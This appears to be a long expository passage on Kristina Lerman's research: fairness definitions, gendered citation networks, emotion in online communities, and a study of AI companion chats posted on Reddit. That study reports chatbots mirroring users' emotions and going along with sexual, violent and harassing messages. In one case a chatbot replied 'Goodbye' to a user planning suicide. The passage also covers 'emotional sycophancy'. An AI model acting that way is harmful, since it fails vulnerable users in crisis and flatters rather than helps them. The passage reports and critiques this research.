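The survey gives ten definitions of fairness. Two of the most common apply to any program that accepts or rejects people. Let A be a person's group (0 or 1), let Y be 1 if the person is qualified, and let Ŷ be 1 if the program accepts them.

Demographic parity requires the program to accept the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equal opportunity requires it to accept the same share of the qualified people in each group:

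P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Suppose that each group has 100 applicants, with 60 qualified in the first and 30 in the second. A perfect selector accepts exactly those 90 people. This satisfies equal opportunity because every qualified applicant in both groups is accepted, but it violates demographic parity because the selector accepts 60 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second.

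To achieve parity with the same 90 places, the selector would have to accept 45 people from each group. At best, it would reject 15 qualified people in the first group and accept 15 unqualified people in the second. Equal opportunity would then fail, because the selector would accept 75 per cent of the qualified applicants in the first group and 100 per cent in the second.

With more places, a selector can satisfy both definitions. It could accept all 60 qualified people from the first group and 60 people from the second, 30 of them unqualified. All the mistakes would then be in the second group. A stricter definition, equalized odds, rules this out by also requiring the program to accept the same share of unqualified people in each group. Let T be the share of qualified people accepted and F the share of unqualified people accepted. Parity then requires

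0.6T + 0.4F = 0.3T + 0.7F

which is true only if T = F. A selector that met both parity and equalized odds would have to accept qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, so it might as well draw names at random.

Mehrabi and colleagues cite a proof of a similar conflict for risk scores. A risk score is calibrated if a given score implies the same actual risk in every group. Except in special cases, a calibrated score cannot also have the same average in every group among people with the same outcome. They advise choosing a definition to suit the use, and also cite work showing that some definitions can, over time, harm the groups they are meant to help.

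The choice between equal opportunity and demographic parity depends largely on how much one trusts the record of who is qualified. Equal opportunity assumes that record is correct. If it has the same faults as arrest data, even a "perfect" selector will repeat them. Demographic parity does not use the record, so it avoids those faults, but it also ignores real differences that an accurate record would show.

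### The survey's influence

The survey is now partly a record of the field around 2019. Its table of research by area lists 11 papers on classification, which covers decisions like the one above, and one on language models. Later writers have used it as a reference work. The guide *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) cites it at least four times in its notes.

By spring 2025, USC offered a course on large pretrained models, the kind behind today's chatbots, that taught fairness together with interpretability (working out how a model reaches its output) and robustness (whether it still works when conditions change). The older definitions of fairness still apply if a company uses such a model to choose between job applicants. They are harder to apply to a conversation, which may not involve a yes-or-no decision or a record of who should have received a yes.

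### Who cites elite scientists

Lerman's next large study of bias was about her own profession. From 2019 her group had a DARPA project to predict which research findings other scientists could reproduce, for which it had collected a very large network of papers, authors, institutions and citations. The researchers wanted to know whether biases in the data were affecting their predictions. Her ISI colleague Jay Pujara recalled in *Breaking the Glass Ceiling in Science by Looking at Citations* (Cohen, 2022) that Lerman suggested looking at gender and institutional prestige.

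In *Gendered citation patterns among the scientific elite* (2022), Lerman, Yu and colleagues studied 766 members of the US National Academy of Sciences, including 120 women, in seven fields. Existing members elect new ones for distinguished research, so in theory everyone studied had reached a similar level of recognition. The team identified each member's gender from the pronouns in biographies. For each member, they built a network of the scientists who had cited or been cited by that member, with arrows showing the direction of each citation.

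On average, men received more citations over their careers. Women's networks had fewer peers, a greater proportion of women and more links among members. Women also returned a larger share of the citations they received.

The researchers trained a program on 75 per cent of the scientists and used it to predict the gender of the rest from their networks. Its accuracy was about 80 per cent, according to Physics World's *Machine learning can accurately predict a scientist's gender based on citation data*. University of Michigan School of Information's *Researchers find gender disparities limit academic reach and recognition* (2022) gives a top figure of 78 per cent. Neither figure means much without the proportions of men and women in the test group, since always guessing "man" would be right 84 per cent of the time in the full sample. The differences between the men's and women's networks are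 better evidence than the program's accuracy.

The team made the same comparison between members at more and less prestigious universities and found few significant differences. Members from less prestigious universities are also a minority in the academy, so minority status alone does not seem to explain the pattern among women.

Lerman and her co-authors concluded that gender still plays a role in scientific success. Their study was observational, so they recorded differences but did not test what caused them. Women may be more common in small research specialities, where people cite one another more often whatever their gender. The academy elected few women in earlier decades, so its female members may also be younger on average and have had less time to collect citations. Pujara told Cohen that the team did not know the cause, which could be collaborative habits, social biases or something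 else.

Lerman advised mentoring young women to build strong networks deliberately, because a woman needs to be "well-embedded" to gain recognition. This may be good advice, but the study cannot test it because everyone in the sample had already been elected. To find out whether close networks help women get elected, researchers would at least have to compare these women with similar women who were not elected.

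### A model of unequal citation

Lerman told Physics World that the differences might arise because both men and women prefer to cite men and because already famous scientists attract more citations. She said a paper on how these two effects could combine was in progress. Four years later, *Emergence of Structural Disparities in the Web of Scientific Citations* (2026), by Nettasinghe and Krishnamurthy with Lerman and Nazanin Alipourfard, presented a model of this.

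They measure inequality by dividing the citations each group receives by the citations it gives, then dividing one group's ratio by the other's. If women and men each give 100 citations, and women receive 80 while men receive 120, the measure for women is 0.8 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.67. A value of 1 means equality. In real data from six large fields, the value for women was consistently below 1. It was lowest in political science and economics and closest to 1 in psychology. Authors at the top 100 institutions are also a minority, but their value was consistently above 1, so minorities are not always at a disadvantage.

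In the model, a citation network grows one link at a time. Authors with many links are more likely to get the next one, and the chance that a proposed link forms also depends on whether the two authors belong to the same group. Small preferences in whom people cite can then build up into large gaps. Raising the share of women among new authors is often not enough to close the gap if these preferences stay the same. The model reproduces differences between real fields, which makes the explanation plausible, but other causes could produce similar figures.

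In a second follow-up, *The Tilted Playing Field for Women in Science* (2026), Rusti, Hussain and colleagues, including Lerman and Pujara, analysed nearly five million papers from 100 leading journals and conferences. Authors at the ten top-ranked universities were about four times as likely as everyone else to have published more than 100 of these papers. At the most elite universities, women and men had similar advantages over other researchers of the same gender. Below the top 100, where 88 per cent of the researchers work, women gained little from being at a higher-ranked university, while men still benefited.

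Men also had more collaborators at universities of a different rank from their own. Rusti and colleagues write at one point that this difference "drives" the gap, but they acknowledge as a limitation that observational data cannot establish cause.

### Fellowship, teaching and "socially-embedded AI"

In 2022 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) elected Lerman a fellow, an honour that recognises significant contributions over about ten years. According to Ballon, in *Kristina Lerman Elected an AAAI Fellow*, she was the third ISI researcher to receive it, after Craig Knoblock and Yolanda Gil. The stated reasons were her research in machine learning and on cognitive biases in social networks. Ballon describes her as best known for her work on the friendship paradox. Lerman dedicated the award to Rumi Ghosh, her second doctoral student and her co-author on the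 Digg and Twitter studies, who had died the year before.

That spring Lerman and Morstatter taught a USC course called Fairness in Artificial Intelligence. It covered definitions of fairness, bias in social data and the effects of both on learning algorithms, and it filled 52 of its 53 places, according to USC's *Data Science 531* (2022). Lerman taught it again in spring 2023 with Keith Burghardt, when USC listed 58 students across two sections.

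Her group at the USC Information Sciences Institute (ISI) took the name Socially-Embedded AI Lab, or SEA Lab. Socially-embedded AI systems take part in human relationships, for instance by influencing who meets whom or what people see. Lerman told Ballon that "social behaviors change qualitatively when you add AI algorithms" to people's connections. According to ISI, the group plans to find the biases in real-world data, build fair models from those data, and use the models in systems that reduce antisocial behaviour. The institute now lists large language models first among Lerman's research interests under "Socially-Embedded AI", followed by fairness and bias.

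## Emotion online, AI companions and the move to Indiana, 2022 to 2026

Lerman and Hogg's model of Digg used a single number, r, to represent everything that made people vote for a story once they had seen it. Much of Lerman's recent research is about emotion, both in messages and in the people who read them, which the model did not include separately. Her current subjects, according to her profile at the USC Information Sciences Institute, include online influence campaigns, harm to mental health and affective polarization, which is favouritism towards one's own political side combined with hostility towards the other.

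This work relies on programs that detect emotion in text by scoring each message for emotions such as anger, joy and fear. Researchers can then average the scores over large numbers of messages and compare, for example, what people write to allies and to opponents.

### Political groups and eating-disorder communities

In *Cyberpsychology*, the abstract of a February 2026 keynote, Lerman summarises similar findings. Messages between people on opposite political sides contain more anger, disgust and toxic language, while messages within a side contain more joy and more shared fear. Lerman thinks this shared fear strengthens the group and makes its members feel safe, which would help explain why people like echo chambers (networks of the like-minded) even though these deepen political divisions.

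She sees something similar in online communities that promote eating disorders. Members support one another, but the group also makes self-harm seem normal. In Lerman's account, the emotional support draws vulnerable people further in, their harmful beliefs grow stronger, and recovery becomes harder. She compares this to online radicalization.

Lerman attributes much of this to emotional contagion, in which seeing other people's emotions changes one's own. That is hard to establish from posts alone. People choose which groups to join, so the members of an angry group may have been angry before they joined. They may also all be reacting to the same news. The Digg studies had the same difficulty separating a friend's influence from a shared interest. People may also write to political opponents mainly when something has annoyed them, in which case those messages overstate how angry they usually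 are. Even if the differences in tone are real, they do not by themselves show that emotion "drives" division, as the abstract says it does.

### From USC to Indiana

Lerman is now Professor of Informatics at Indiana University's Luddy School of Informatics, Computing and Engineering. She joined ISI in June 1998 and spent 27 years at USC, which suggests that she moved in about 2025. The first version of her study of AI companions, from 2025, still gives her USC address. Some online biographies, including one on an ISI page, still list her old post.

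At Indiana she is also on the faculty of the Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe), a research centre that studies how information and manipulation spread online. OSoMe's *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) describes work on polarization, AI-driven manipulation and well-being, funded by the Knight Foundation and others. Its executive director, Caitlin Watkins, writes in the report that researchers find it increasingly hard to get the data they need. Private chatbot conversations are an obvious example, since the companies that run the chatbots hold the records.

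### Thirty-nine thousand screenshots

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika and Character.AI are two of the best-known services. Most research on AI companions had used interviews and surveys, which depend on what people remember and are willing to tell. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) instead studied screenshots of conversations that people had posted on Reddit. Minh Duc Chu is a doctoral student at USC, and Lerman is the last of the five authors. They revised the paper heavily in late 2025, and the results below are from that version except where noted.

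The team collected 321,273 posts and 1.9 million comments from nine Reddit forums about AI companions, covering January 2022 to December 2023. They found 39,554 images of chats, about 87 per cent of them from the forums for Character.AI and Replika. Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can read images, transcribed each chat and labelled every message as the user's or the chatbot's. Three people checked a sample of 200 screenshots and found that the model had the text right 99 per cent of the time, the order of messages 93 per cent and the speaker 89 per cent.

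The main analysis covers more than 17,000 of these chats. They are short and date from 2022 and 2023, when chatbots were much less capable than today's. In the first version, which used the larger set, the median chat had five messages, so a typical screenshot shows two or three replies from the chatbot.

### Guessing at the users

Reddit does not record its users' ages or how they cope with stress, so Chu and colleagues inferred the character of each forum from its overlap with others. A program first gave every forum a vector, or list of numbers, such that forums with many of the same members had similar vectors. The researchers then picked pairs of forums that differ mainly in one respect. For age, one pair was AskMen and AskMenOver30. The difference between the two vectors gives a direction from young to old:

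direction = average over pairs of (vector of older forum − vector of younger forum)

A forum's age score measures how far its vector points in that direction. For coping, the pairs went from forums such as SuicideWatch and selfharm to Meditation and Mindfulness.

The AI companion forums scored as younger, more male and less healthy on the coping scale than forums about human relationships. The gender difference was not statistically significant in the comparison with romantic forums alone (p = 0.065). The first version also reported that 40.8 per cent of the companion forums' connections, measured by shared users, were to mental health forums.

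These scores describe forums and can mislead about individual members. A 50-year-old man who posts in a young forum, for example, counts as part of a young community. The comparison group includes forums for parents, married people and people over 30, so almost any forum about a new app would look young beside it. Three of the four forums that mark the old end of the age scale are in that group, though so are two that mark the young end.

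The coping score is harder still to interpret. It places a forum near the unhealthy end because its membership resembles that of SuicideWatch, where people in crisis talk to others. Posting there may reflect distress, but it can also be a sensible way to seek help, so researchers would have to ask companion users how they cope.

### How chatbots respond to feelings

The study centres on emotional mirroring, which means answering a person with an emotion that matches or fits the one they expressed. Psychologists regard it as one way infants bond with parents and adults become close. Chu and colleagues scored every message from 0 to 1 on each of eight emotions (joy, sadness, disgust, fear, surprise, anger, love and optimism), using a program trained on labelled Reddit comments.

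They first compared the chatbots' and users' average emotion scores over a whole chat. The chatbots showed more optimism and love than the users and less anger and disgust, but most of these differences were tiny. They measured the differences with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a score from one side is higher than a score from the other, minus the chance that it is lower. Only optimism (0.254) and love (0.148) reached the paper's threshold of 0.147 for a small effect.

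Next they asked whether the two sides' emotions move together. They used dynamic time warping, which compares two sequences even when one may run ahead of the other. If a user's messages go calm, sad, sad, cheerful and the chatbot's go calm, sad, cheerful, the method matches the chatbot's one sad message with both of the user's and counts the sequences as the same. Real partners were 0.74 standard deviations closer than users and chatbots randomly paired from different chats, so the chatbots were not giving everyone the same stock cheerfulness. But two or three replies make a very short sequence, and real partners also share a topic, which would bring their emotions closer anyway.

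The researchers then paired each user message with the reply that followed. For all eight emotions, the chatbot's strongest emotion matched the user's more often than chance would predict. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.18. For a table of eight emotions by eight it is

V = √(χ² ÷ 7n)

where χ² measures how far the table departs from chance and n is the number of pairs. With the reported χ² of 11,105, n must be about 49,000. In a sample that large even a weak relation is statistically significant, so the size of V is more informative than the p-value, and 0.18 is modest. It rose to 0.23 when the user's message was strongly emotional.

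A set of regressions separated the effects of the user's different emotions. Each had the form

chatbot's anger = constant + b₁ × user's anger + b₂ × user's disgust + … + b₈ × user's love

with one equation for each of the chatbot's eight emotions. Matching was again the main pattern, and it was strongest for love, fear, joy and sadness. When users were sad, the chatbots became less joyful but more optimistic, which is roughly what a kind friend might do.

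None of this rules out the simpler explanation that a user and a chatbot acting out a sad story together will both write sad lines throughout, without either one responding to the other's mood. In the best test, the researchers checked whether, when a user's score for some emotion went above 0.5, the chatbot's next reply had more of that emotion than its average in the same chat. It did, by 0.019 for anger, 0.052 for sadness and 0.084 for joy, and the increase was larger than for the other emotions. These increases are small on a scale from 0 to 1, but they may be underestimates, since a short chat's average probably includes the reply being tested. In a chat with three chatbot replies, the true rise over the other two would then be 50% larger.

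Transcription errors could have the opposite effect. The model misidentified the speaker about one time in nine. If it attributed part of a user's message to the chatbot, the message and the supposed reply would match because the same person had written both.

There is good evidence for some mirroring, because it appeared in several different tests, but not for strong mirroring. The chatbots did not copy the users' style. Users swore, while the chatbots' most distinctive words included "smiles", "laughs" and "nods".

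### Abuse, sex and self-harm

Chu and colleagues ran the users' emotional messages through OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text for harmful content. In 26.78 per cent of chats, at least one message scored above the threshold. The tool flagged harassment in 13.53 per cent of chats, violence in 10.47 per cent, sexual content in 7.93 per cent and self-harm in 0.75 per cent, with some chats falling into more than one category.

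The chatbots played along or flirted in 60 to 70 per cent of replies to sexual and violent messages and 45 per cent of replies to harassment, and refused or changed the subject less than 10 per cent of the time. Polite refusals rose to 12 per cent for self-harm. In one example, a user wrote about planning to die that night, and the chatbot answered "Goodbye". The paper calls this kind of chatbot a "polite enabler" because it stays courteous while encouraging whatever the user brings up.

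The percentages for replies are rough, because another model, GPT-4.1, sorted them and agreed with human judges only 61.3 per cent of the time. Playing along is also hard to interpret, because the two biggest themes in the chats were role-play, often with characters from games and anime, and romance or sex. A user who attacks a chatbot in a superhero story wants it to fight back, but it is dangerous for a chatbot to treat a real plan for suicide as part of a story. The self-harm cases are the most worrying result in the paper, even though they are the rarest.

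The figure of 26.78 per cent is a poor guide to how often people abuse chatbots in general. The authors acknowledge that people choose which screenshots to post on Reddit, and that these probably include too many sensational chats and tests of the chatbot's limits. Three of the nine forums were for uncensored or erotic chats, though they supplied only about 9 per cent of the images.

### Does mirroring lead to attachment?

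Chu and colleagues think mirroring may explain why people become attached to chatbots. They also worry about what they call emotional sycophancy, in which a chatbot goes along with a person's feelings as other chatbots go along with a person's opinions. Someone who feels hopeless would then have that hopelessness confirmed. But a good listener also offers sympathy, and the two can look identical in writing. They differ in what happens to the person afterwards, which a screenshot cannot show. Chu and colleagues call for controlled studies that follow people over time and use their full chat histories.

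A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues sets a stricter standard for attachment. Under this standard, which Dolan (2026) describes in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, an attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, relies on them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from them. The reviewers examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and found meaningful bonds, but not enough evidence of true attachment or of a distinct addiction.

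*Illusions of Intimacy* measures how chatbots write, not any of the four, and infers from psychology what this might do to people. The review also has limits. The records of its original search had been lost, and it does not present its list as complete. Twelve studies fail to show attachment, but this may be mostly because researchers have seldom tested for it properly.

Other research gives a more mixed picture of the users. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed the top posts in a Reddit community of more than 27,000 people with AI partners. Many had started using a chatbot for practical tasks rather than to find a relationship. They reported less loneliness and better mental health. That sample is selective too, since people who enjoy an AI relationship are the most likely to join a forum celebrating it. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites a survey of 123 Replika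 users in which those who rated the relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms.

### The After Babel essay

Lerman and Chu described the study for a general audience in the essay *Artificial Intimacy*. It appeared on After Babel, a newsletter by Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, and Zach Rausch. In his book *The Anxious Generation*, Haidt blames life on screens for much of the decline in young people's mental health.

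Lerman and Chu first explain why chatbots are good at this. A language model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of human writing, and because that writing is full of feelings, the model also learns how people express and respond to them. Its developers then have raters score its replies and train it to produce more of the kind those raters like. The result is a companion that is always available and rarely disagrees.

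Lerman and Chu mainly argue that teenagers learn to handle rejection, ambiguity and other people's needs through relationships in which these come up. If a young person's closest companion mirrors every mood and never says no, they may not learn this. Lerman and Chu compare the situation to the early years of social media, which they believe spread among children before anyone understood the harm it would do. They also worry that people will come to expect the same easy agreement from friends and partners. Another concern is what companies will do with records of users' fears and desires.

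The study supports only part of this. It shows that chatbots in 2022 and 2023 often matched users' emotions and seldom refused them. It did not follow any children, and its evidence that users are young comes from the forum scores. Lerman and Chu acknowledge that the method for inferring users' traits needs more validation and that very little is known about how children respond to chatbots. They also cite research in which lonely students credited a chatbot with preventing suicidal thoughts. The essay makes a reasonable case for studying young users soon, but its comparison with social media relies heavily on assumptions about what such studies will find.

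OSoMe's annual report shows that Lerman's new colleagues differ about such worries. One of them, James Shanahan, is co-writing a book that places today's concerns about social media in the context of 50 years of public anxiety about young people and new media.

### Recognition in 2025 and 2026

The International Conference on Affective Computing and Intelligent Interaction, which covers research on computers and emotion, nominated *Illusions of Intimacy* as one of its best papers. According to OSoMe, a podcast by the television psychologist Dr. Phil also featured the study.

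On 17 February 2026 Lerman gave a talk at Indiana on emotion as the "hidden driver" of social behaviour online (CNetS, *Kristina Lerman Talk*, 2026). She gave a keynote with the same title at the ACM International Conference on Web Search and Data Mining, held in Boise, Idaho, from 22 to 26 February. In the keynote she brought together her work on politics, eating disorders and chatbots, and presented social media as an "emotional ecosystem" whose users affect one another's feelings as well as pass on information. She based part of her argument on dynamical systems models, which describe how a population changes over time, as her rate equations did for teams of robots.
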